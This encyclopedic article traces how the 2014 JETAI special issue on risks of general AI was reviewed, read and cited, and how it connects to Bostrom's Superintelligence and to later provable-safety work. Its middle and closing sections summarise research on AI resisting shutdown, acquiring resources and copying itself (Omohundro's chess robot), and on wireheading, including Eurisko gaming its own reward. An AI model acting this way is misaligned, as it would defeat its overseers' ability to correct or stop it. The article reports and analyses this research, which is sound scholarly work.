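# Reception and influence of the 2014 special issue of the Journal of Experimental &amp; Theoretical Artificial Intelligence on the risks of general AI

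## What the issue contained and how its papers were chosen

In 2014 the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI), a Taylor & Francis journal, published a special issue on "Risks of General Artificial Intelligence" (volume 26, number 3). It contained an editorial and nine papers. The editor was Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher with posts at Oxford University and at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki. The papers grew out of a conference at Oxford in December 2012. They all dealt with the harm that machines with general intelligence might do to humanity, and what people could do about it in advance.

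### The risk argument and the two institutes behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. MIRI (2014) explained that an AGI would reach its goals in arbitrary surroundings as consistently as the chess computer Deep Blue could win from arbitrary positions on the board. Yampolskiy and Fox (2013) noted in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that some writers reserve the term for engineered systems and exclude software copies of human brains. The 2014 issue used the broader sense, since one of its papers is about such copies.

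Müller's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), summarises the argument for worry. Nothing suggests that human intelligence is a ceiling, so machines could go far beyond it. AI development seems to be speeding up, and intelligent machines would speed it up further. The result could be superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all areas, and humans might then lose control over their own future. Müller thought that even a 3% chance of extinction would justify research into the risk, since nobody would stay on a plane with a 3% chance of crashing.

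A machine need not be hostile to pose these risks. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the staff wrote that an advanced AI might, as a side effect, use up carbon, oxygen or physical space that people need to live.

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It dated its founding to 2000 and said it had spent twelve years mostly building a movement before it turned to research at the end of 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford. He also advised MIRI, and according to MIRI the two institutes' staffs regularly worked together.

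### The AGI-Impacts conference

FHI held the conference on "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", or AGI-Impacts, at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December 2012. It immediately followed AGI-12, the fifth in a series of conferences for researchers trying to build human-level general intelligence. Müller counted about 150 participants at AGI-12 and reported that the vast majority stayed for AGI-Impacts, which he took as a sign that they were open to questions of security. Free admission probably helped. A notice in ILLC's *News and Events* shows that the organisers had promised it to everyone at AGI-12. The first audience for these papers therefore consisted largely of people trying to build AGI.

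Bostrom and Müller led the academic side. Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, all research fellows at FHI, helped them, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side. The Singularity Institute offered a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI at either conference.

### The editorial and the nine papers

In the order of the issue, the contents were these:

- Müller's editorial introduces the papers and closes with his reservations about the whole field.
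- Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, argues that rational systems will tend to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their goal, and proposes building safe systems in stages with the help of mathematical proof. Steve Omohundro worked at Self-Aware Systems.
- Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, classify forecasts about AI and examine five well-known ones, with a poor verdict on experts' sense of timing. Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh were at FHI. Kaj Sotala contributed while he was a researcher at MIRI, as MIRI's *New Paper* records.
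- Ted Goertzel, a sociologist at Rutgers University, argues in "The path to more general artificial intelligence" that narrow techniques brought most progress so far, and that the next decade or, more likely, 25 years will depend increasingly on more general ones.
- Brundage, in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, holds that building moral rules or moral judgement into machines cannot guarantee good behaviour, and would not secure good social outcomes even if it worked technically. Miles Brundage was at Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes.
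- Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, surveys wireheading, an agent's tampering with its own reward signal instead of doing its task, and finds the problem unsolved for highly capable machines. Roman Yampolskiy taught computer science at the University of Louisville.
- Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AI company Novamente, describes in "GOLEM" a design that might keep its original goals while it radically improves its own intelligence.
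- Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, modify AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, so that it learns values from other agents and does not simply maximise reward. Both belonged to the Russian group AIDEUS, and they also had posts in St Petersburg and Marseille respectively.
- Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes to turn an argument of the philosopher Alan Gewirth into a formal proof that any rational, purposeful agent must accept a moral principle. András Kornai worked at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and Boston University.
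- Sandberg, of FHI, asks in "Ethics of brain emulations" whether a software copy of a brain, such as a laboratory animal's, could suffer or have rights. The press release, Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), introduces whole brain emulation as a way to get software intelligence by scanning a particular brain and copying its structure.

### From 39 submissions to nine papers

The organisers planned the journal issue before they had any papers. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Call for Papers* (2012) announced that JETAI would publish a selection in 2013. It asked for abstracts of about 400 to 800 words by 31 August 2012 and promised decisions by 30 September. The call went out on an AGI mailing list and on Less Wrong, a web community close to the Singularity Institute, where the post *AGI Impacts conference in Oxford in December* (2012) asked readers to share the call.

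Thirty-nine submissions arrived by the deadline. The organisers accepted 11 of them (28%) after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The 28% is the acceptance rate for talks at the conference, not for papers in the journal. To judge by the call, the reviewers saw an outline of at most a couple of pages. (The Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) gives a deadline for "paper submissions", but the instructions on the same page are to send an abstract.)

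The eleven accepted abstracts and two keynote talks, by Omohundro and the computer security writer Bruce Schneier, made thirteen possible papers. Müller wrote that nine of them came in on time and passed a further review by the editor, which included a software check for plagiarism. The issue includes Omohundro's talk but not Schneier's, which was on the theory of trust in his book *Liars and Outliers*. Eight of the eleven accepted abstracts therefore became published papers, about a fifth of the original 39. Müller did not say whether the other three authors missed the deadline or he turned them down, so it is unclear how strict this last stage was.

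According to the dates on the papers, JETAI received the paper by Armstrong and colleagues on 28 March 2013 and accepted it four weeks later. It received Yampolskiy's on 7 April and accepted it on 10 June, about nine weeks later. Outside referees could have reviewed the papers in that time, but Müller mentions only his own review of the full papers.

In *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2012) describes his talk as invited, so it never went through the anonymous round. By 26 February 2013, a month before Armstrong and his co-authors submitted their paper, Omohundro was listing his own as forthcoming in the special volume. Neither he nor Müller mentions a separate referee for it.

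"Peer-reviewed" has two meanings in this issue. For eight papers, anonymous reviewers assessed a proposal and an editor then reviewed the finished text. On the available evidence, only an editor reviewed Omohundro's paper. The difference matters more because that paper went on to draw by far the most readers.

Armstrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg all submitted to the conference they helped to organise. Double-blind review offers some protection against bias, but in a field this small a reviewer could often have guessed who wrote a paper. Müller did not explain how the committee handled proposals from its own members.

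The issue came out after the year the journal had planned for it. According to the contents page of the Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence's *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the nine papers went online between 8 April and 15 May 2014, and the editorial followed on 24 June. At some point before publication, Müller dropped "impacts" from the title because most authors had written about risks.

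### How far FHI and MIRI supplied the authors

Two of the nine papers, the one on predictions and Sandberg's on brain emulation, had authors employed by FHI or MIRI. The predictions paper had authors from both.

The count changes if looser ties are included. According to radical_negative_one in *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute in 2008 and later advised it, but rejected its arguments about the need for "Friendly AI". He had also founded the AGI conference series. A much later MIRI staff page lists Omohundro as an adviser and Armstrong as a research associate, but that does not establish that either held the post in 2012. Yampolskiy and Sotala wrote a survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk, which MIRI issued as a technical report in 2013. Kornai thanks Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, for criticism, which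 does not amount to an affiliation.

On the widest reasonable count, five papers have an author with some tie to one of the two institutes. The others are by Brundage, Kornai, Ted Goertzel (Ben's father), and Potapov and Rodionov. The issue therefore included work from outside FHI and MIRI, but it did not represent opinion in AI research at large, because its authors had answered a call addressed to people already interested in AGI or its dangers.

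Some of the best-known researchers have no paper in the issue. Bostrom co-organised AGI-Impacts and spoke at AGI-12 but did not contribute one, and Müller instead refers readers to Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. The nine papers also include none by Bill Hibbard, who won the Singularity Institute's prize for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", or by Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute who gave a talk on whether untrustworthy brain emulations could help to make trustworthy ones.

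### Was it an early venue?

The issue was early, but its papers cite several academic publications that came before it. In 2010 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published David Chalmers's "The singularity: A philosophical analysis", a long paper that set off a debate among philosophers. In 2012 Müller edited a special issue of *Minds and Machines* on the philosophy of AI (volume 22, number 2). It contained Bostrom's "The superintelligent will", the source of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can serve any goal, good or bad. Kornai's paper in the 2014 issue is largely an attempt to limit the damage if that thesis is true. Also in 2012, Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, with a chapter on friendly AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute and another on machine ethics by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. Yampolskiy and Fox's paper on safety engineering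 appeared in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in 2013.

Some ideas in the issue were older. Omohundro had set out his "basic AI drives" at the first AGI conference in 2008, and by 2014 they were familiar enough for Armstrong and his co-authors to include them among the five famous predictions they assessed. Their paper directly follows Omohundro's in the issue. JETAI had also covered the related subject of machine ethics before, in a 2000 article on artificial moral agents.

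When the publisher turned the issue into a book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) called it the "first edited volume on the risks of AI" and AGI-Impacts the first conference on them. The claim about the book is true in a narrow sense. *Singularity Hypotheses*, an edited volume published four years earlier, had some chapters on the same dangers, but it covered the whole idea of a technological singularity, while Müller's book was entirely about risk. As for the conference, the Singularity Institute had been running its Singularity Summit since 2006, but it counted the Summit as movement-building, whereas AGI-Impacts had a call for papers and reviewers. Both claims are wrong if "first" means the first time that scholars could read academic work on these risks.

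The 2014 issue added a set of nine papers on one theme in an AI journal, whereas the *Minds and Machines* issue and the Chalmers debate had addressed philosophers. The AI journal was not prominent, with a 2013 impact factor (a measure of how often other articles cite a journal's recent papers) of 0.527.

Müller also wanted distance from the earlier discussions. He observed that no author in the issue used the word "singularity" for the future of AI, and that only one submission had it in a title or subtitle. He considered the word "pretty much discredited in academic circles", except for Chalmers's paper and the debate about it. He also complained of amateurism and vitriol, even in the comments printed in *Singularity Hypotheses*.

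### The editor's doubts

Müller then asked whether his own contributors were on the right side of that line. He called it a serious question "whether rigorous work is even possible at this point". Nobody knew what form general AI would take or when it might arrive, and the AI of the day was too unspecific to narrow the possibilities. If general AI turned out to be far more intelligent than the people studying it, they might never understand it, however much they learned. He warned that work under such conditions risked looking more like "theological speculation" than like science or analytic philosophy.

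Müller's sharpest objection was to the assumption that a superintelligence will be an agent with goals, "rather like us". Proposals to make it friendly, to confine it, or to trust in its goodness all rely on this assumption, but Müller thought such a system might have no individuality or goals. He pointed to the classic critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, and to more recent cognitive science, which in his reading makes full agency one of the less likely outcomes. He also doubted that the assumption was coherent. If nothing can have real goals without being able to feel pleasure and pain, then people must treat a machine with goals ethically, so controlling it is not the only problem.

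This objection applies to much of the issue. Omohundro's drives, Yampolskiy's reward functions, Ben Goertzel's goal preservation, Potapov and Rodionov's value learning and Kornai's proof all concern agents that pursue goals. The paper on predictions does not depend on AI systems being such agents, and neither does much of what Sandberg says about the suffering of emulated brains.

Two of the papers partly address the other complaint, that too little is known to say anything rigorous. Potapov and Rodionov worked with AIXI, although it is far too inefficient for practical use, because conclusions about so general a model would probably carry over to real systems. Kornai looked for limits that bind an agent whatever its design, just as no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass. Both papers still assume that the machine acts on purpose, so they respond to Müller's complaint about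 method but do not address his point about agency.

Müller repeated the same worries nearly word for word in the 2016 version of the editorial, where he listed "ideological fervour" alongside theology as something the field might come to resemble.

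## Publication beside Bostrom's Superintelligence, and who read the issue

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain nine days after JETAI published Müller's editorial online. The book soon became the leading one on catastrophic AGI risk, the possibility that AGI does serious harm to humanity on a global scale. Some readers may therefore have come to the 2014 issue because of the book or the publicity around it.

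### The order of events

At least three of the nine papers existed more than a year before the book came out: by June 2013 Omohundro had posted a preprint of his on his own website, and JETAI had accepted those by Armstrong and colleagues and by Yampolskiy. The events of 2014 came in this order:

- 8 April: JETAI put four papers online, those by Ted Goertzel, Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, and Potapov and Rodionov.
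- 10 April: Omohundro's and Brundage's papers followed.
- 14 April: Sandberg's paper went online.
- 17 April: two news sites, Defense One and Phys.org, carried articles about Omohundro's paper.
- 25 April: the paper by Armstrong and colleagues went online.
- 1 May: *The Independent* ran a warning about AI by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists.
- 15 May: Kornai's paper went online, the last of the nine.
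- 24 June: Müller's editorial went online.
- 3 July: *Superintelligence* came out in Britain.
- 3 September: Amazon's release date for *Superintelligence* in the United States.
- 16 September: JETAI published a page of corrections to the issue.

The journal's dates come from the contents page of *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, and the book's British publication date comes from the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014). On 16 July, BillK (2014) told the Extropy mailing list, in a post titled *Superintelligence*, that Amazon's British shop had the book but American customers could only pre-order it for September.

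Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek warned in *The Independent*, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that little serious research on the risks was being done outside non-profit institutes, and named four, including FHI and MIRI. They did not mention the papers then appearing in JETAI, seven of which had no author employed by FHI or MIRI. The blogger Eugene Wei quoted from their text in *We should take Skynet seriously* on 22 April, before *The Independent* published it.

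Bostrom and the JETAI authors wrote in parallel. The Library of Congress number for Superintelligence begins with 2013, the year the Library assigned it (ECU Libraries, 2014), so the book was on its way to publication before any of the papers came out in the journal. Bostrom and the authors were not strangers, though, since he had helped to run the conference that led to the issue.

### A press release about a chess robot

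Taylor & Francis made Omohundro's paper free to read and promoted it in April 2014 with a press release, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* The release begins with a joke about a chess computer that might be a very sore loser, then compares the danger to the plot of *The Terminator*. In its main quotation, Omohundro answers people who think they can always unplug a dangerous robot. He argues that a robot built to win at chess cannot win any games once unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that.

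The press release lists four kinds of harmful behaviour: self-protection, resource acquisition, improved efficiency and self-improvement. Omohundro's abstract lists replication instead of self-improvement. The release mentions his proposal to build a sequence of provably safe systems only in its last paragraph.

On 27 April, in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, Omohundro (2014) thanked the publisher for the free access and the press release, which he said had made his paper the most downloaded in JETAI's history. The paper had been online for 17 days, and *Superintelligence* came out more than two months later, so the book cannot explain the paper's initial surge of readers.

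Omohundro listed 17 articles about the paper, including items in French, Spanish, Dutch and Romanian. Fewer journalists had read the paper than the list suggests. At least two entries have the same headline, about preventing an arms race in autonomous systems, and one is a newspaper's selection of the week's best quotations. Another, from the magazine *Reason*, was published on 31 March, ten days before JETAI put the paper online.

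The fullest example is Patrick Tucker's *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising* (2014), on the military news site Defense One. Tucker introduced the paper through *Transcendence*, a film opening the next day about a power-hungry computer program. He explained that a program judges every decision by its utility function, a measure of how well an outcome serves the program's goal, and called robots "utility function junkies". He quoted the chess passage at length and concluded that the more logical the robot, the more likely it is to fight to the death. He ended with the US military's plans for lethal autonomous systems, which he said would become harder to turn off without better safeguards.

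Tucker's word "junkies" distorts the argument a little, because it suggests a machine that craves a stimulus and repeats whatever produced it. In the passage he quotes, the chess robot compares possible futures and works to avoid the ones in which it can no longer play. Tucker reported the remedy, including Omohundro's comparison with the wooden scaffolds that ancient builders used to support an arch until it was complete. But he left out the mathematical proofs that are supposed to make each stage safe, so readers of the article would have learned little more than the advice to slow down and build in layers.

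Other outlets added less. Phys.org's *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014) reprints the publisher's text almost word for word under a calmer headline. *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), on the political site Hot Air, is an extract from Tucker's article that includes the chess passage and the line about fighting to the death. Omohundro observed that most of the coverage was about the dangers of uncontrolled AI and only some also discussed safe development.

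According to IEET's *Singularity 1 on 1*, his work on "AI drives" was already attracting international interest before the press release and had been featured in James Barrat's recent book *Our Final Invention*.

The attention continued into the autumn. Omohundro (2014) announced on his website that Jerry Kaplan's Stanford course on the philosophy, ethics and impact of AI would discuss the paper on 23 October, and that he would give a talk five days later. His slides reused the paper's title and updated its case for economic pressure with recent investments, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind, which he put at $500 million. In the same month, Defense One again asked him for comment, this time on the US Navy's experiment with a swarm of autonomous boats. All of this attention concerned one author and one paper, and none of it shows that students or journalists read the rest of the issue.

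### Article views up to June 2015

The publisher counts "article views", which are PDF downloads plus views of the full text on its own site. These are the totals on 9 June 2015, with each item's Altmetric score, a measure of online attention such as news stories and social media posts:

| Item | Article views | Altmetric score |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | 17,559 | 148 |
| Sandberg | 2,020 | 77 |
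| Müller's editorial | 1,075 | 1 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 702 | 4 |
| Brundage | 526 | 7 |
| Ted Goertzel | 194 | 5 |
| Yampolskiy | 144 | none listed |
| Potapov and Rodionov | 97 | none listed |
| Kornai | 62 | none listed |
| Ben Goertzel | 52 | none listed |
| Corrections | 46 | none listed |
| Total | 22,477 | |

Omohundro's paper received 78% of the views. The median for the nine papers is 194 views, about a ninetieth of his paper's total. Publication dates explain very little of this gap, because Omohundro's paper had been online for 14 months and Kornai's, the last to appear, for almost 13.

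These figures count views rather than readers. Someone who opened the full text and then downloaded the PDF could add two views, and many who followed a link from a story about killer chess robots may have read only the abstract or the first page. The figures also miss everyone who read a copy elsewhere, such as the preprint on Omohundro's site. That could matter a good deal for the least viewed papers, whose most likely readers were specialists who knew where to find a free copy.

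Sandberg's paper, which ranks second, also had a press release, about whether software can suffer. Together the two papers account for 87% of the views, and they have by far the highest Altmetric scores. Publicity is the obvious explanation, but the publisher may have picked these two because chess robots that kill and software that suffers would interest more people than a modified version of AIXI anyway.

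In his editorial for the later book, Müller wrote that papers in the issue were downloaded about 20,000 times from JETAI's site in the issue's first year. This fits the publisher's figures reasonably well, since they cover two more months and include page views. But his statement that "our volume generated significant interest" is misleading about the issue as a whole, because Omohundro's paper had nearly four-fifths of the traffic and the other papers together account for 4,918 of the total.

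Müller added that three of JETAI's five most downloaded papers were by then from the issue. Going by the 2015 figures, the third of these would be either the editorial, with 1,075 views, or the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, with 702. Around a thousand views was apparently enough to reach the top five, so Sandberg's 2,020 was very high for JETAI, and the 194 for Ted Goertzel's paper may have been normal.

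### The 2016 book

According to Müller, these downloads led the publisher to suggest turning the issue into a book with some recent material added. CRC Press, which belongs to the same group as the journal, published it in 2016 as *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Müller lists its contents as a new version of his editorial, the nine papers in their original order, and two new chapters. Sandberg's chapter has a slightly longer title in the book, "Ethics and Impact of Brain Emulations".

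In the new chapters, Daniel Dewey examines strategies for a fast takeoff, in which AI moves from roughly human ability to superintelligence too quickly for people to adapt, while Mark Bishop sees no good reason to worry about human extinction from AI. Bishop would rather people attend to dangers that are certainly coming, such as military uses. According to Müller's summary, Bishop thinks that machines will never reach superintelligence because they will lack consciousness, understanding and insight. This argument would fail if a machine without consciousness or real understanding could still plan and act better than people.

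Müller took the two chapters as signs of a wider split between "normal ethics", concerned with the challenges for AI, and "existential risks", concerned with the challenges for humanity as a whole. He criticised the second camp for neglecting the philosophy of mind, complaining that Bostrom had dealt with consciousness and mental content only in a footnote and had not mentioned the research on how thinking depends on having a body.

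Müller did not side with Bishop either. He accepted Dreyfus's point that the history of AI is full of first steps that led nowhere, like a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon. He also accepted Bostrom's reply that failed predictions do not show that AI is impossible. He thought researchers should study the consequences of superintelligence, since nobody could rule it out, and also take the arguments about its limits seriously.

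The division is less neat in the papers themselves. Bishop's example of a risk worth worrying about is military use. Omohundro also starts with military use, because he expects military and economic competition to push designers towards the autonomous systems he considers dangerous. Tucker, writing for readers interested in defence, treated the two concerns as one.

### The effect of Superintelligence

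Müller said the issue's downloads prompted the book. In the book's editorial, he also wrote that the idea of existential risk from AI had "gained currency" since the issue came out, and he gave as reasons Bostrom's book, the article by Hawking and his co-authors, and a stream of media stories. He did not claim that the issue had caused any of this. The current and past presidents of the AAAI, the main academic AI association, had felt the need to respond. They placed doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact" but urged colleagues to help study the risks. By then, a publisher had good reason to expect a book on AI risk to sell, whatever the issue's download figures.

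The view counts have a similar problem. The count for Omohundro's paper covers 14 months, 11 of them after the British publication of *Superintelligence*, and a cumulative figure does not show when the views came. Monthly figures would help considerably to separate the effect of the press release from that of the book.

Views of the less-read papers give a rough check on how many readers *Superintelligence* led to the issue. Three of these papers, by Kornai on the orthogonality thesis, Yampolskiy on reward tampering and Ben Goertzel on preserving an AI's goals, were close to the book's concerns and had 258 views between them. Even if all those views came from Bostrom's readers, the book led very few people to the journal's site for these papers. It might have led more to Omohundro's paper, which was free and already well known.

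*Superintelligence* was not the only other influence. Scientific American traced the warnings by Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk to an initiative by the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Brundage linked Gates and Musk to Bostrom's book, which both men had recommended. Both accounts may be partly right, and neither involves the special issue.

In his 2015 review *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage called the book "by far the best work on these issues to date". He wrote that earlier work on long-term AI risk had mostly been confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books, and gave as examples Omohundro's 2008 paper, *Singularity Hypotheses* and Barrat's book. Neither this list nor his references include the JETAI issue, although he had a paper in it. Modesty does not seem to be the reason, since he cited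 a forthcoming chapter of his own. A short review is not a survey of the literature, but the omission suggests that the issue did not stand out even to a contributor describing the field before Bostrom.

In June 2019 Taylor & Francis, the journal's publisher, supported a podcast series called *How Researchers Changed the World*, hosted by Kaitlyn Regehr, a lecturer in media studies (University of Kent, *Kaitlyn Regehr interviews Steve Omohundro about AI*, 2019). The fourth episode, which runs 33 minutes (fyyd, *How Researchers Changed the World*, 2019), was about Omohundro's 2014 paper. Omohundro announced the episode by saying that the paper was the most read in JETAI's history. The publisher's press release for the episode, *How can we ensure Artificial Intelligence is not destructive to society?*, starts with the same chess example as in 2014 but adopts Bostrom's vocabulary, changing "chess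 robot" to "superintelligent machine".

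## What later work cited from each paper

### Eleven citations by June 2015

By 9 June 2015, Crossref, a registry of citations between scholarly works, had counted eleven citations of the nine papers. The publisher's listing in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* shows two each for Omohundro's and Kornai's papers and one for each of the others. The commercial citation databases Web of Science and Scopus had the same numbers.

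Most of the eleven citations probably came from inside the issue. Müller's editorial cites all nine papers, so it may account for one citation of each, leaving two from elsewhere. This is an inference, because the listing doesn't name the citing works. But seven papers had exactly one citation each, even though their views ranged from 52 to 2,020, and a single work citing all of them would produce that pattern.

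The ranking by citations does not match the ranking by article views. Kornai's paper had the second-fewest views but as many citations as Omohundro's, which had the most views. The citation counts are so small that one more citation would change the ranking. Fourteen months is also a short time in academic publishing, and someone who read one of the papers in the summer of 2014 might have had nothing in print by the following June.

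No later citation count covering all nine papers is available, so the evidence after 2015 consists of individual works that name one of the papers in their text or reference list. These works can show what an author took from a paper, but they are not enough to rank the papers. They include clear citations of Omohundro and Yampolskiy but none of Armstrong and colleagues, Brundage or Sandberg, though other authors may well have cited those three papers.

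### The chess robot and its earlier versions

Besides stopping people from unplugging it, the chess robot in Omohundro's argument has reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it find better moves, and to copy itself, so that it could keep playing if one machine failed. Its goal gives no weight to the people who own the computers. Omohundro thought that most simple utility functions would cause harm in this way, so choosing a more innocent goal than chess would not usually help.

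Most of Omohundro's argument was six years old when JETAI published it. He had used the chess robot example in "The Basic AI Drives", his paper for the first AGI conference in 2008, and again in a 2012 book chapter. Anyone citing the argument can therefore cite an earlier version instead. For the drives, the 2008 paper is arguably the correct choice because it came first.

Even other contributors to the issue cited Omohundro's older paper. Armstrong and colleagues, who assessed it as one of five famous predictions, thought it was much better as a warning of what could happen with general AI than as a statement of what must happen. They also considered it a good simplified model for other predictions to build on. Yampolskiy cited it for examples of people and programs that cheat their own measures of success. JETAI received both of these contributors' papers within six weeks of Omohundro posting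 the preprint of his new one, so they had little opportunity to use it.

The same thing happened even after the JETAI version came out in 2014. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a blog at Utrecht University, attacks the idea that a computer built to win at chess would threaten anything in its way. The blogger had found the 2008 paper through a Vox article and noted that Bostrom's book also mentions it. The JETAI version had come with a press release about the same chess robot.

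### From safe stages to provable safety

The JETAI paper differs from the 2008 one mainly in its remedy. Omohundro proposed using formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification, to create autonomous systems that are safe but limited. Designers would then build more powerful systems in stages, with high confidence of safety at each stage, an approach he called the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy". He had already outlined it in the 2012 chapter, but he valued the idea enough to publish part of the JETAI preprint separately. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, added that future computing infrastructure would have to protect itself against harmful autonomous systems, since safe design would not be enough if other people were building unsafe machines.

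Omohundro later returned to the remedy with the physicist Max Tegmark. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wrote that their approach "traces back" to a 2018 talk by Tegmark, Omohundro's JETAI paper (which they date to 2013) and a 2023 talk by Omohundro. This is the clearest evidence that any paper in the issue led to later work, although Omohundro is crediting his own paper.

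Tegmark and Omohundro's central claim is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof is easy even when finding it was hard. People could therefore demand a proof of safety from an AI they do not trust or understand. The main tool is proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which software comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted hardware that would run only software with such a proof.

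They applied this to a terrorist group that uses AGI to design and spread a virus. The design program would not produce a molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans. If someone got around that, the graphics chips would not run an uncertified program, the DNA synthesis machine would not start without its own proof, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not fly.

In the 2014 JETAI paper, safety depends on building each generation of systems carefully before starting the next, while in the 2023 paper much of the protection comes from machinery around the AI that checks what it may run or do. These checks also help against misuse, because a malicious user with a freely downloadable AI would still need chips to run it on. The later approach requires far more coordination, including a global industry standard for hardware.

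Tegmark and Omohundro divided creating proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and considered the last two tasks the hard ones. They gave seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, as an example of what people had managed "with gargantuan effort". AI would have to do such work quickly and at scale.

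They expected that it soon would, because AI was improving quickly at proving theorems. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath, a collection of machine-checked mathematics, and in 2022 a Meta system proved 82.6%.

Writing the specification can be hard. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed out that it is quite easy to specify formally that only users with valid credentials can get into a computer. But nobody has a comparable definition of a molecule that is safe for humans, still less of an AGI that does no serious harm. They recommended starting with easier, well-specified problems such as computer security.

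AI safety researchers could have become interested in formal proof through many sources other than Omohundro's paper. Researchers have used formal methods on hardware and software since the 1980s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, cites work on formally verified collision avoidance for aircraft but does not cite Omohundro.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is more closely related. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, along with David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They describe a family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to check the AI against the specification. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they want developers to be responsible for demonstrating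 safety, as the makers of other safety-critical systems are. The overlap in authors connects this framework to the 2023 paper, but it does not establish that the other fifteen authors took anything from JETAI.

The 2024 framework is also becoming a substitute. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper about safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use), cites it. The framework has Omohundro among its seventeen authors and presents a version of the idea that is ten years newer.

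Two other contributors to the 2014 issue doubted that AGI could be proved safe. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, who was "quite unconvinced" that provably safe AGI is feasible. Goertzel argued that such a proof would belong to the mathematical theory of computation, whereas a real AGI acts in the physical world, so a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. He also suspected that any design that could be proved safe in advance would need an impossible amount of computing power.

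The 2023 proposal partly avoids this objection. If hardware checks each program or action, nobody has to prove anything about the AGI's whole mind. But the proof that a particular action is safe still depends on a model of the world, and the model can be wrong. Goertzel's point about physics applies more strongly to biology, where the models are much worse.

### Wireheading

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* demonstrably used only one paper from the issue, Yampolskiy's, which it cited for the word "wireheading". The term comes from 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate the reward centre of their own brains by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it without rest and lost interest in food and water.

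When Yampolskiy wrote, there were few examples from machines. Both of his came from Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. One night Eurisko changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries. It then did nothing until morning, and so made no errors. Another time, it produced a rule that only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so it got credit for almost everything that went well.

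Lenat responded by keeping the code for the reward function where Eurisko could not change it. Yampolskiy expected this to work for early systems but fail for a superintelligent one, which could break the protection, get someone else to break it, or put pressure on its designers. Another proposal would let an agent edit its reward function but reset the function after a short time, though the agent could make one temporary edit after another. Armstrong's "utility indifference" adjusts the reward function so that the agent does not care whether a particular event happens. Yampolskiy thought that indirect actions or third parties could get around it.

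Yampolskiy reported an opposing view that agents might not want to wirehead if they value states of the real world rather than the reward signal itself, just as a person who wants their children to be safe would not be satisfied with a drug that made them believe it. He was not persuaded that this solved the problem for machines above a certain level of ability.

Yampolskiy's paper is largely a survey, so almost every idea in it has another possible source. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites several of these: work by Daniel Dewey, Bill Hibbard, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, and Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, as well as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yampolskiy's paper is one of its 170 references. Still, one of the best-known documents in AI safety cited a paper that had 144 recorded views in its first 14 months.

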